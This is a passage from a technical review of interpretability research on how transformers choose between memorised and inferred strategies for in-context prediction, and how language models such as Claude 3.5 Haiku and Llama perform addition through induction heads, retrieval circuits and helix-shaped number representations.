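In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) measured more exactly how close trained transformers come to ideal predictors. They drew new parameters for every training sequence, so there was no fixed list of tasks to memorise. The ideal predictor is therefore the Bayesian predictor for the whole family of sources, the counterpart of G. Their sources were mostly Markov chains with up to 64 symbols, in which observations in one context carried information about other contexts.

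Two-layer transformers came close to the ideal predictor when this shared structure was visible in the tokens. When it was hidden, transformers needed more layers and more training to come close. In one source, each of 16 symbols stood for a pair of independent coordinates, and the assignment of symbols to pairs changed with every sequence. After 1,024 tokens, the ideal predictor's loss was 0.038 bits per token higher than that of a predictor given the true parameters. The corresponding gap was 0.143 and 0.134 bits in two runs of two-layer networks, and 0.040 bits in both runs of eight-layer networks with more training.

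The transformer also matched the ideal Bayesian predictor where that predictor does badly. Feder and Urbanke scrambled the symbols of a source so that it no longer belonged to the training family. The Bayesian predictor's theoretical lasting loss was 2.237 bits per token, and the transformer's loss was 2.309. A network that had only learned to give good answers would not be expected to have nearly the same loss.

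In one experiment, they trained a network on a mix of sequences from three families of sources, without marking which family each sequence came from. The ideal predictor takes a weighted average of the three families' predictions and updates the weights of that average after every token. A four-layer network's predictions after four tokens were within about 0.005 bits of this average. A transformer can therefore learn to reproduce a mixture whose weights depend on the prompt.

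Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, warn that matching a network's predictions is not enough to identify the inference that produced them. In their example, two priors for a regression problem lead to the same average prediction, although one implies a single likely answer and the other implies two separate ones. They instead had the network continue a prompt many times and estimated the task from each continuation. The spread of these estimates shows which tasks are plausible under the network's predictions.

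With this method, Aswadi and colleagues again found shifts between memorising and generalising in urns, regression and Markov chains. For urn prompts of 16 balls, the effect of task diversity appeared in the estimated tasks but not in the predictions. For regression with eight training tasks, unfamiliar prompts gave a spread that matched neither M nor G. The researchers could not tell whether the network was doing something else there or the method's assumptions had failed.

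### One mechanism can produce the average

A simple case shows why a good fit does not establish two mechanisms. Suppose that training used only one urn, 60% red, and that a network's output is an equal average of M and G. M is now always 0.6. After four balls, r of them red, the average is

½ · 0.6 + ½ · (r + 1)/6 = 0.383 + 0.083r.

A network could count the red balls and apply this linear formula without computing M or G. The weighted average would still fit its outputs perfectly on every prompt of four balls.

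The problem remains with more urns, although the formula becomes more complicated. M and G both depend only on the number of balls of each colour, so any average of them is also a single function of those numbers. The same is true of bigram retrieval and bigram inference, which use the same transition counts. Feder and Urbanke argue that transformers imitate Bayesian prediction by using attention to collect the counts and MLP layers to learn a map from counts to forecasts. One such map could produce M early in its range, G at another point, and anything between them elsewhere.

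A weighted average can also fit well when the network is actually switching between algorithms depending on the input. If a network used one algorithm on half of its prompts and another on the rest, the best single weight would be ½, and the remaining squared error would be a quarter of the squared distance between the two predictions. In Park and colleagues' task, after 400 states, bigram inference has about 40 observations of each state, and its predictions differ from the true probabilities by a squared distance of about 0.016. Bigram retrieval is almost exact on a training chain. Switching between the two would therefore leave an error of about 0.004, so an error of 0.005 at that boundary would be consistent with switching.

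### Observations that would separate the explanations

One useful test that needs only the outputs is whether the weights change with the prompt. In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, the weights depend on training time and task diversity but are the same for every prompt. A single Bayesian predictor whose prior gave half its probability to the two training urns and half to urns in general would adjust them to the prompt. Four red balls are 2.9 times as probable under the general half, so that half's weight would rise from 0.5 to 0.74. The predicted chance of another red ball would then be 0.77, instead of the 0.71 given by equal weights.

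Some evidence suggests that the weights given to each strategy change with the prompt. Park and colleagues' networks did better on new chains than fixed weights would predict, which is consistent with unfamiliar prompts shifting weight towards inference. They suggest that a circuit may trigger retrieval mainly on familiar sequences. With 32 chains, they found that the blend changed with the length of the prompt.

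Letting the network continue the prompt, as Aswadi and colleagues did, would test the same point. With fixed weights, M keeps moving the share of red towards that of a training urn, so every sufficiently long continuation should end near 30% or 60% red. With the mixed prior, about 74% of continuations should settle at other values.

Comparing averaged probabilities with averaged logits would also help, since two circuits that add their logits would not produce the linear average that both groups fitted. But all of these tests concern the rule for combining predictions. A single mechanism could follow any of the rules, so counting mechanisms requires interventions inside the network.

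For the two urns, an interchange intervention would be a clear test of whether a network computes M and G separately. A network that averages the two equally gives red a probability of 0.71 after four red balls. After four blue balls, M gives red a probability of 0.33 and G gives it 0.17. If the network computes M separately, researchers should be able to change M alone by copying an internal value from the blue prompt into the red one, and the output should fall to 0.58. If the network has only the counts and one map from counts to answers, copying the counts would change the whole prediction, and the output should fall to 0.25. Failing to find a way to change one predictor's contribution without the other's would be evidence against separate mechanisms, but the search could have missed them.

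## Predicting sequences from context: whether the strategies have separate circuits

A single mechanism can produce outputs that look like an average of two strategies, so researchers have to look inside a network to find out how many mechanisms it has. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) did this for the Markov-chain task that Park and colleagues had studied. They found one circuit for inferring a chain's rule from the prompt and another for retrieving a chain learned in training, although both run through the same few layers. Studies of two other tasks found different amounts of overlap. In one task, the strategies share the second half of their circuit, and in the other they seem to share almost nothing.

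### Four strategies and their signatures

Gibson and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one attention head and one MLP in each layer. The training sequences were 256 states long and came from K different chains of ten states each, with K between 8 and 1,024 in the main runs. The candidate algorithms are the four that Park and colleagues used. To see how they differ, suppose that training used two chains with only two states, one that changes state with probability 0.9 at every step and the other with probability 0.1, and that the prompt is 0, 1, 0, 1.

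| Strategy | What it takes from the prompt | Probability that the next state is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram inference | how often each state occurred | 0.50 |
| Bigram inference | which states followed earlier 1s | 0.67 |
| Unigram retrieval | which training chain fits the state frequencies | 0.50 |
| Bigram retrieval | which training chain fits the transitions | 0.90 |

Both chains spend half their time in each state, so unigram retrieval cannot distinguish them and averages their predictions. Bigram retrieval can distinguish them because three changes of state in a row are 729 times as probable under the chain that changes often.

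The researchers matched a network to a strategy by computing the KL divergence between the network's predictions and the strategy's, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. They averaged it over all positions, giving equal weight to sequences from training chains and from new chains. The new chains help distinguish retrieval from inference, because the two strategies converge on the same prediction when a training chain produces a long prompt.

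The outputs went through the stages that Park and colleagues had reported. After unigram inference, networks trained on few chains switched to unigram retrieval and then to bigram retrieval, while networks trained on more chains switched to bigram inference and, at intermediate K, later to bigram retrieval.

Gibson and colleagues also measured the share of the first layer's attention that goes to the immediately preceding state, and the share of the second layer's attention that goes to positions just after earlier occurrences of the current state. For each layer, they computed the effective number of positions it attends to, e^H, where H is the entropy of the attention weights. This number is 256 if a layer spreads its attention evenly over 256 positions, and 1 if it attends to a single position.

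| Strategy in the outputs | First attention layer | Second attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| Either unigram strategy | spread over the prompt | no characteristic pattern |
| Bigram inference | on the previous state | on states that followed the current one |
| Bigram retrieval | on the previous state | spread over the prompt |

The attention patterns changed at the same points in training as the outputs. Circuit tracing separates the two unigram strategies, which the attention patterns do not. The network has 23 connections, counting every route from one block to a later one. For each connection, the researchers replaced the vector passing along it with its average over 512 sequences and measured how much the predictions changed. They kept the connections with large effects, cut all the others at once, and then tried adding or removing single connections.

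In the circuit for unigram inference, the first attention layer averages the states in the prompt, and the first MLP turns this average directly into logits. Unigram retrieval starts from the same average, but the first MLP also receives the current state, and the two MLPs together produce the remembered transition probabilities.

### The induction head

Bigram inference uses an induction head, which Olsson and colleagues described in language models in 2022. Suppose the prompt is 3, 7, 1, 3, 2, 5, 3, 7, 4, 3. In the first attention layer, each position attends to the one before it and adds that state to its own vector, so the vector for the first 7 now also records that it followed a 3. In the second attention layer, the final 3 attends to every position whose stored previous state is 3. Those positions hold 7, 2 and 7, so their average gives 7 a share of two thirds. In the traced circuit,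 the first MLP also re-encodes each pair of states before the matching, though an induction head does not strictly need this step.

Training has to get both layers right, because stored previous states are of little use without matching, and matching finds little without stored previous states. To study how this happens, Gibson and colleagues reduced the network to a much simpler one in which two numbers dominate: δ, the strength of previous-state attention in the first layer, and β, the strength of matching in the second. Near the start of training,

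dβ/dt ≈ I · H_N / 3N

dδ/dt ≈ F / 3N,

where N is the length of the sequence, H_N is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, and I and F are positive constants that depend on the chains. F is about 0.08 for ten states and reflects the fact that a chain is slightly likelier than usual to be back in the same state after two steps. These weak pushes slowly raise β and δ until attention becomes sharply selective, at which point the loss drops suddenly.

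The push on δ comes mainly from a path that runs from the first attention layer straight to the output. This path helps build the induction head, but the finished head does not use it. To test the theory, the researchers resampled the second-to-last state of every sequence, which removes the tendency to return. As predicted, δ then grew with the square of time rather than linearly.

The theory also predicts that, with sequences of fixed length and plain gradient descent, an induction head forms in time proportional to N/log N. Simulations matched this prediction, except in networks with the rotary position encoding that the main transformer uses. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found instead that the time grows with the square of the context length, using a different minimal task and a modified transformer. The effect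 of length therefore seems to depend on the task and architecture.

### A circuit that encodes, pools and decodes

For bigram retrieval, the first attention layer again fetches the previous state, and the first MLP turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector λ. The second attention layer does no matching. It averages these vectors over the whole prompt, and the second MLP combines the average with the current state to give the prediction:

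φ = average of λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ) over the prompt

prediction = ψ(current state, φ).

The encoding λ has to treat each pair as a unit. If λ were the sum of one vector for each state, its average would depend only on how often each state occurs, and the two chains in the example above would give the same φ. Attention alone produces only such sums, so this circuit needs the first MLP.

Gibson and colleagues tested the role of φ with an interchange intervention. They took a network trained on 128 chains, ran it on a sequence from chain A, and saved the output of the second attention layer. They then inserted that output while the network processed a sequence from chain B. The network predicted from B's current state using A's transition probabilities. The same swap worked for unigram retrieval when they replaced the output of the first attention layer instead.

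This shows that φ carries the information about the chain that the network needs, but φ could still be a compressed set of transition counts. Results from linear decoders trained on φ suggest that it is not. As long as K was not too large for the network's width, the decoders recovered more information about which chain had produced the prompt than an encoding of the counts would be expected to give. There was also no sign that the network had optimised φ to represent the counts. Retrieval in these networks is therefore more than one setting of a single map from counts to predictions, a possibility that output fits alone could not rule out.

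### A race between circuits

The boundary between networks that form an induction head and networks that start retrieving is sharp. Gibson and colleagues counted an induction head as formed if the matching share of second-layer attention rose above 0.45 during the first 10,000 training steps. By this criterion, the threshold number of training chains, K₁*, was about 94. They also trained 64 networks on the same 94 chains from different starting weights, and each network either formed an induction head early or had not formed one after 50,000 steps.

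Their explanation is a race. Memorising takes longer as K grows, while an induction head takes about the same time to form at any K. Suppose that two circuits give the correct next state the probabilities p_a and p_b, and that the network's prediction is roughly

θ · p_a + (1 − θ) · p_b.

Training raises θ whenever p_a is higher than p_b. It also adjusts circuit a in proportion to θ and circuit b in proportion to 1 − θ, so at θ = 0.9 circuit a gets nine times as strong a training signal. A small early lead can then decide which circuit wins, even if the other would eventually have predicted better. This argument for a single winner depends on how fast the circuits learn, whereas the weight-decay argument depends on the size of their weights.

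The equation is an intuition, since the researchers did not find anything in the network that acts as θ. But they tested its main prediction, that changing how fast one circuit forms should move the threshold. When they cut the gradient on previous-state attention to a tenth of its size, which slows the formation of the induction head without changing what the network computes, K₁* roughly doubled. Giving the second MLP the true identity of the chain, which speeds up memorising, raised K₁* about tenfold.

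Slowing the gradient is a cleaner test than revealing the chain's identity, which also makes retrieval more accurate because the network no longer has to infer the chain from the prompt. Revealing the identity would therefore raise the threshold even if networks just used whichever strategy had the lower loss. That explanation is plausible, since the ideal unigram retriever does better than ideal bigram inference at small K and worse at large K.

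Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect of starting weights in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*. Several in-context circuits could solve the task in the attention-only transformers they studied, and the initial weights determined which circuit came to dominate, with sharp boundaries between the regions of initial weights that favoured each one.

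### When generalisation is temporary

An induction head that forms first may not last, because retrieval can still reach a lower training loss. With 128 chains, the ideal bigram retriever comes close to its best performance after about 100 states, whereas ideal bigram inference needs about 10,000 states to perform comparably. When sequences have only 256 states, a network can therefore predict its training chains better by switching to retrieval, though it then does worse on new chains.

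Gibson and colleagues measured how long this takes, from when the induction head forms until the training loss falls below that of ideal bigram inference. These times fitted a curve proportional to 1/(K₂* − K)², which goes to infinity as K approaches a second threshold, K₂*, of about 7,000 chains. According to them, networks generalise permanently above this threshold.

They also counted how many chains a network had memorised, meaning those on which its loss was more than 0.001 below that of ideal bigram inference. They chose this margin because the loss of networks trained on unlimited chains varied by about that much. The number of memorised chains rose gradually during training. With more than about 256 training chains, the projected final share memorised fell below 100%, and a straight line through these shares reaches zero at about 5,000 chains. Both estimates of K₂* are extrapolations,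 and a network that memorises slowly enough would look the same as one that never memorises.

The limit seems to come mainly from decoding. In a simplified version of the retrieval circuit, removing one hidden layer from the decoder lowered the threshold tenfold, while adding a layer to the encoder hardly changed it. A longer φ raised the threshold steeply.

The number of memorised chains changes gradually, and it is the best evidence about the network while one strategy replaces the other. A network that has memorised only some of its chains may switch by input, using retrieval for those chains and inference for the rest, or it may run a single circuit that is more accurate on some chains than on others. The researchers did not trace circuits separately for memorised and unmemorised chains, so either is possible.

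Gibson and colleagues traced the inference circuit in a network trained on 1,024 chains and the retrieval circuit in a different network, trained on 32. In networks that ended in bigram retrieval with 64 or 128 chains, the traced circuit needed many more connections to reproduce the network's predictions. They associate the extra connections with networks between the two thresholds, though 64 is below their estimate of K₁*. Some of these connections might be remnants of an induction head. The interchange of φ still worked in the 64- and 128-chain networks, so the main part of the retrieval circuit was present.

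A circuit can also carry out more than one strategy. The encode-pool-decode circuit learns bigram inference without any induction head when training uses many chains and φ has at least about 100 numbers, enough to hold all 10 × 10 transition probabilities. An experiment on full transformers confirmed this by forcing the second attention layer to average evenly. All four strategies still appeared once the network was about 100 wide. Bigram inference in the outputs is therefore not enough to identify the circuit behind it.

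### A second layer that two strategies share

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) studies a classification task in which a network can read the answer from the prompt or remember it from training. The prompt shows two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a new drawing of one of them for the network to label. The task used 12,800 characters, and each kept the same label throughout training. The networks had two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs.

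Suppose character A has label 7 in training and character B has label 12. The researchers tested which strategy was dominant by swapping the labels in the prompt, so that A appears with 12 and B with 7, and then asking for A's label. A network that uses the pairings in the prompt outputs 12, and one that uses the pairings from training outputs 7.

Networks first learned to use the prompt. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, both strategies were present, and after that the remembered pairings dominated. But the final strategy also needed the prompt. The network chose the correct label over the other label 98.7% of the time when the correct label appeared in the prompt paired with the wrong character, but almost never produced it when it was absent. Singh and colleagues call this hybrid *context-constrained in-weights learning*.

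The in-context strategy is an induction head. A first-layer head copies each character into the vector of the label that follows it, and second-layer heads match the new character to that copy and output the label. In the hybrid strategy, the first-layer heads attend to the label itself instead of the character before it. The researchers suspect, but could not directly verify, that these heads turn the label into a typical image of its character, which the second layer can then match as before.

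To show that the second layer is shared, the researchers took versions of the network from earlier in a training run and replaced their second layer and output weights with those from the end of the run. Except early in training, each version behaved almost exactly as before, including the versions that relied on the in-context strategy. When the researchers instead froze the embeddings and first layer partway through training and let the rest keep changing, the network kept the strategy it had at that point. The switch between strategies therefore takes place in the first layer.

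Sharing also helps the in-context strategy form. When the researchers trained a network on prompts with random pairings, where only the in-context strategy works, it made little progress for a long time. It learned quickly once they gave it the second layer from the end of the ordinary run. That layer had once been part of an in-context circuit, so they repeated the experiment with second layers from a network trained only on data that requires the hybrid strategy. Layers taken after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences still enabled in-context learning, but earlier and later ones did not.

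But once the hybrid strategy has fully formed, it prevents the in-context strategy from appearing. When the researchers switched the hybrid-only network to the ordinary data early in training, the in-context strategy appeared for a while and then faded, but it never appeared when they switched late. They borrow the term "coopetition" for this mix of help and competition between strategies.

They also built a small mathematical model of the process, with the loss

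(E₁ + μ) · E₂ + α · |a|² · |d|².

E₁ is the error of the in-context strategy, which needs the vectors a, b and c to be right, and E₂ is the error of the hybrid, which needs d, b and c. The shared vectors b and c represent the second layer. The last term penalises having a and d together, and μ gives the hybrid a long-run advantage. Because d is longer than a, it takes longer to learn, so E₁ first falls and then rises again as d replaces a.

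When μ = 0, the model predicts that the in-context strategy persists. In the real task, this strategy is at a disadvantage because it has to match two different drawings of a character. When Singh and colleagues used the same drawing in both places, the strategy persisted as predicted, both in the small networks and in twelve-layer transformers. However, the model assumes the sharing and competition that it represents.

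### Two mechanisms for neighbouring predictions

*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (Daniels, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that uses different mechanisms for successive predictions in one prompt. Each prompt contains segments of several time series, with a label before each segment. Each series gives the successive positions of a point in five dimensions, which moves at every step by a fixed rotation or reflection specific to that series. When a label appears again, its series continues from where it stopped. The labels change with every prompt, so the network has to learn them from the context.

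To predict the first point after a repeated label, the network must use the label to find the right series. For later points, it could use the label again, or ignore it and work out from the latest point which series has resumed. The network learned to predict later points fairly early, but could not predict the first point until about 15 million training examples with one series in the prompt, and about 25 million with five.

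Daniels and colleagues then gave the trained network prompts in which a label pointed to the wrong series. The error on the first point rose sharply, but the errors on later points hardly changed. They also made all the series pass through the same point just after the repeated label, so that only the label could show which one had resumed. With two series, the error on the next prediction was close to 1, compared with about 0.01 in the ordinary test, so the network did not use the label for that prediction even though it was in the prompt.

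The division is not complete. Early in training, the network ignored a label that had not appeared in the prompt and continued the series correctly. After about 30 million examples, shortly after it learned to use labels for the first point, such a label made its later predictions worse, as if a new series had begun.

To find the circuits, the researchers pruned the network's 32,936 connections separately for the first and second predictions. They kept 200 connections for the first and 40 for the second, and the two sets did not overlap.

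| | Error on first point | Error on second point |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| 200-connection circuit | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| 40-connection circuit | 0.32 | 0.02 |

The errors are better evidence for two mechanisms than the lack of overlap is. Two random sets of these sizes would have no connection in common about 78% of the time, and different connections can still run between the same heads. However, if both predictions used one mechanism, the sets would probably overlap far more than random ones do. The study lacks a control that prunes the network twice for the same prediction to show how much two such sets normally overlap. The researchers also used only one arrangement of five series and a network from an earlier training run, and they call for wider tests.

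The researchers found a similar gap in OLMo 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters whose developers released versions from throughout its training. The prompt gave two examples of translation between Spanish and English, labeled "X" and "Y" instead of with the languages' names. Accuracy on the second token of the translation improved gradually, while accuracy on the first jumped at around 50,000 training steps. The gap disappeared when the labels were the languages' names, so before the jump the model already knew how to begin a translation but had not learned to infer the task from arbitrary labels. The timing matches that in the small network, but the researchers did not trace circuits in OLMo 2.

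### Separate, shared or reused

The time-series network comes closest to having separate mechanisms. Its 40-connection circuit predicts the second point reasonably well without any of the 200 connections used for the first, as the removal test requires, although the circuit's error is five times that of the full network. The characters network fails that test because removing its second layer would disable both strategies.

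The Markov-chain circuits are harder to classify. In both bigram circuits, the first MLP encodes pairs of states, the second attention layer passes these encodings on, and the second MLP helps to produce the logits. The circuits differ in what determines where the second attention layer attends, and in whether the first MLP also sends the current state directly to the second MLP. If a network keeps its first layer when it moves from inference to retrieval, it does the reverse of the characters network, which keeps its second layer and changes its first. Singh and colleagues ran a test that combined layers from different points in training, but Gibson and colleagues did not. Without such a test, similar first layers in two separate networks do not show that a single network keeps its first layer when it changes strategy.

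Network size also limits how separate two circuits can be. With one head and one MLP per layer, the circuits must share components, so "distinct" can only mean that those components do different things. The time-series network had twelve layers with eight heads each, and could keep its mechanisms separate. Larger models also have room to do this, but their mechanisms are not necessarily fully separate. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task much as φ does. It finds that the two kinds of head are "distinct but correlated" in GPT-2 and Pythia language models.

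## Arithmetic in language models: several routes to one sum

When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it appears to estimate the size of the answer by one route and find its last digit by another. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced both routes in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Other groups have proposed that language models add by using a large collection of narrow rules, or by representing numbers on circles as the small modular-addition networks do. These accounts may all describe one mechanism. It is also unclear whether Haiku's two routes count as two algorithms, because Haiku needs both to produce 95.

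### Two routes to 95

To add 36 and 59, the model has to output 95 without writing out any working. On the size route, a unit that responds to a number near 36 plus a number near 60 activates a unit for sums near 92. On the last-digit route, a unit that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 activates a unit for sums ending in 5. Together, the two routes point to 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

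Lindsey and colleagues call the units for pairs of numbers lookup-table features, because each stores something like one entry in an addition table. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on methods, explains why the model needs this step. A unit that adds one contribution from each number and is active when the total is above zero cannot respond to all pairs that sum to 5 and no others. If it is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because those two pairs contain the same four contributions. The model therefore has to detect narrower combinations first and then collect them.

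The routes feed into a later feature for sums ending in 95, which raises the logit of 95. Earlier features also act on the logits directly, each raising the answers that fit its pattern. Suppose that the size route gives a bell curve of probability centered on 92 with a standard deviation of 4, and that the last-digit route adds 5 to the logit of every answer ending in 5. For answers from 0 to 198, the size route alone gives 95 a probability of 7.5%. The last-digit route alone gives it 4.7%, because it favors all 20 answers ending in 5 equally. Adding their logits gives 95 a probability of 73%, with 85 second at 21%, whereas averaging the two probabilities would give 95 only 6%.

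### How to build an attribution graph

Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers studied a substitute model whose units are easier to interpret. They took five steps to build an attribution graph, a diagram of which units influenced which others on one prompt.

1. They trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of Haiku's MLP layers. It has 30 million units, called features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token.
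2. They ran Haiku on the prompt and added an error term wherever the features failed to reproduce an MLP layer's output. They also fixed the attention patterns at their values on that run, so that the substitute gave exactly the same output as Haiku.
3. With those parts fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from tokens, earlier features and error terms. Each contribution became an arrow in the graph.
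4. They kept only the features and arrows with the most influence on the answer. This typically removes nine tenths of the features and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains.
5. They labelled the remaining features by the inputs that activate them, and grouped similar ones by hand. For addition, they checked each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

The resulting graph is a hypothesis, because the substitute could reach the same output as Haiku by a different mechanism. The researchers therefore tested the graph on Haiku itself by setting groups of features to the negative of their normal values.

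Suppressing the feature for a first number ending in 6 shut down the last-digit route but left the features for sums near 92 mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98. Suppressing the features for the approximate sizes of the two numbers weakened the size route and left the last-digit route alone. These results are good evidence that the two routes are separate. The answer 98 is harder to interpret. It could mean that the model added 9 to itself, but then suppressing the 9 instead of the 6 should have made it add 6 to itself and answer 92, and it answered 91.

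Lindsey and colleagues also found the feature for 6 plus 9 outside arithmetic problems. It was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. Volume 36 appeared 36 years after 1959, so the year ends in 5, the last digit of 6 plus 9. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The model therefore reuses the last-digit route in different contexts, which one would not expect if it had memorised whole sums.

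### What the graph leaves out

Even the largest transcoder for Haiku had an average reconstruction error of 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues measured the effect of such errors in one representative graph from a smaller, 18-layer model. Before pruning, 61% of the influence on the output came from the words of the prompt through features and attention, and the rest came from error terms. The graphs also show what information attention moved, but not why attention moved it where it did. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their examples as successes rather than a fair sample. They do not report how much of Haiku's addition the two routes explain.

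When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had found the answer, its reply described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. The graph contained no such procedure, though it leaves out too much of the computation to prove that Haiku has no mechanism for carrying. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do addition through a separate process. A model's description of its own method is therefore weak evidence about its algorithm.

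### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied the neurons in four openly available models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They made interchange interventions on one component at a time and measured the effect on the answer. In Llama3-8B, the attention heads and MLP layers they selected had an average faithfulness of 0.96 across the four operations. When average values replaced everything else, these components preserved 96% of the correct answer's logit, relative to the highest logit. This differs from 96% accuracy, because a slightly higher logit for a wrong answer is enough to cause a mistake.

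About 200 neurons in each of the later MLP layers, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. Nikankin and colleagues tried to match each of these neurons to a simple numerical pattern, such as an even first number or an answer between 150 and 180. They accepted a match if at least 60% of the relevant problems overlapped, and this classified 91% of the neurons. For 226 − 68, several neurons each add a little to the logit of 158. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics" because it seems to have no overall order.

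To test the account, they switched off all the neurons of one heuristic type. Accuracy on problems that fit the heuristic fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and it fell less on other problems. Then, for each problem, they removed neurons whose heuristics should apply to it. This reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of other heuristic neurons. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 of these neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero.

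The method seems to fail when the matching heuristic neurons give the correct answer too little total support. Problems that Llama3-8B got wrong had more matching neurons than problems it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support. The group found no sign that heuristics had replaced another mechanism during Pythia's training. However, the analysis began at step 23,000, when the model could already do arithmetic well, so it would have missed a mechanism that disappeared before then.

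### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with the vectors that represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, where the models' accuracy was 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%. They fitted the vector for a number a by a weighted sum of

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

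The period T is the number of steps in one turn of a circle. The circles and the straight-line term a together form what Kantamneni and Tegmark call a generalised helix. On the circle of period 10, the number 36 sits at six tenths of a turn and 59 at nine tenths. Their angles add to one and a half turns, the position of every number ending in 5. On the circle of period 100, the angles add to 95 hundredths of a turn. The short periods therefore give the last digit of the sum, and the long period gives its approximate size.

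To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers gave it a problem with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's vector with the helix fit's vector for the right number. At the best layer, this raised the correct answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real vector. A general-purpose fit of the same size, using nine principal components, raised it by 6.13. The helix therefore captures most of the information in the vector that GPT-J uses for addition.

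Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the later steps in GPT-J. A few attention heads move the helices for a and b to the last position, MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and MLP layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. About 1% of the neurons were enough to solve 80% of the problems. When they replaced these neurons' inputs with periodic formulas, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real values.

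Kantamneni and Tegmark call the method a Clock, but they could not isolate the step that turns the two helices into one. The Pizza also starts with circles and ends with periodic functions of the sum, so the helices alone do not show which method GPT-J uses. The helix for a + b also explained less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that Llama may use additional algorithms, and that the Clock could be one method in an ensemble.

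### Rival accounts or two views of the same neurons

The two groups likely reached different conclusions because one labelled neurons one at a time, while the other looked at what they represent together. The first group would call a neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 a heuristic, while the second would treat it as one of several neurons that write to the circle of period 10. Differences between models cannot explain the disagreement, since both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B.

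*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that these are the same neurons. It identifies 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.2% of the layer's total, that write strongly to the part of the residual stream holding the sum. These neurons fall into separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron in a group adds an arrow to that group's circle, and the arrows together point to the sum's position on it. Removing all 28 neurons reduced addition accuracy from 95% to 24%. Removing all the layer's other MLP neurons instead left accuracy at 86%, although all other layers were still working.

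This makes "bag" a misleading word for these neurons, because their directions fit together in a way that a list of separate rules does not describe. Llama also uses the same neurons for dates. To find the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14, then converts 14 to February, instead of adding modulo 12 directly. When the model named the wrong month, copying its internal sum into an ordinary addition problem still produced the right number in 63% of cases.

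The circles also fit the two routes in Haiku closely, though not completely. Ameisen and colleagues describe the routes' features as high- and low-precision versions of the method that Kantamneni and Tegmark found. But some important features respond to sums that begin with certain digits, such as 9 or 95, and do not fit the periodic description.

In another account, different neurons handle different digits. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, searched Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, OLMo 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B for neurons sensitive to the units, tens or hundreds digit. In Llama 3 8B, they replaced the values of the units neurons during 347 + 231 = 578 with those from 261 + 512 = 773. The model then answered 573, changing only the last digit. Such swaps produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. Baeumel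 and colleagues suggest that many heuristic neurons are parts of these digit circuits, though they base this on a small sample inspected by eye.

Another of their experiments helps distinguish whether the model keeps track of the tens digit itself or only the approximate size of the sum. They started again with 347 + 231 = 578, but swapped in the units neurons from 347 + 415 = 762, where the units produce a carry. If the model combined the new last digit, 2, with an accurate estimate near 578, it should answer 582, the closest number ending in 2. The swap instead raised the probability of 572 far more than that of 582. At least in this model, some mechanism seems to preserve the tens digit itself, and the carry appears to come from a separate one.

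Other work supports a shared mechanism but doesn't settle its details. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) compared arithmetic written as symbols, word problems and Python code in three Llama-3 models. The most important neurons overlapped across the formats. Copying their activations from a format in which the model succeeded into one in which it failed corrected more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions. This is evidence that the models don't switch algorithms between formats, at least in the later layers. But a probe can already read the answer in those layers, so the copied activations may supply a finished answer instead of repairing the calculation.

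Models may still differ in how they add. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that, in models trained on addition from scratch, how the tokenizer splits numbers determines whether circles appear. When a whole answer is a single token, several strategies work, and the resulting representations depend on the optimizer, the rule that updates the weights. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) warns that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in one model. All the studies of existing models described here used language models from 2024 or earlier, so it remains open whether the much stronger models of 2026 add the same way.

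### What errors on one sum would show

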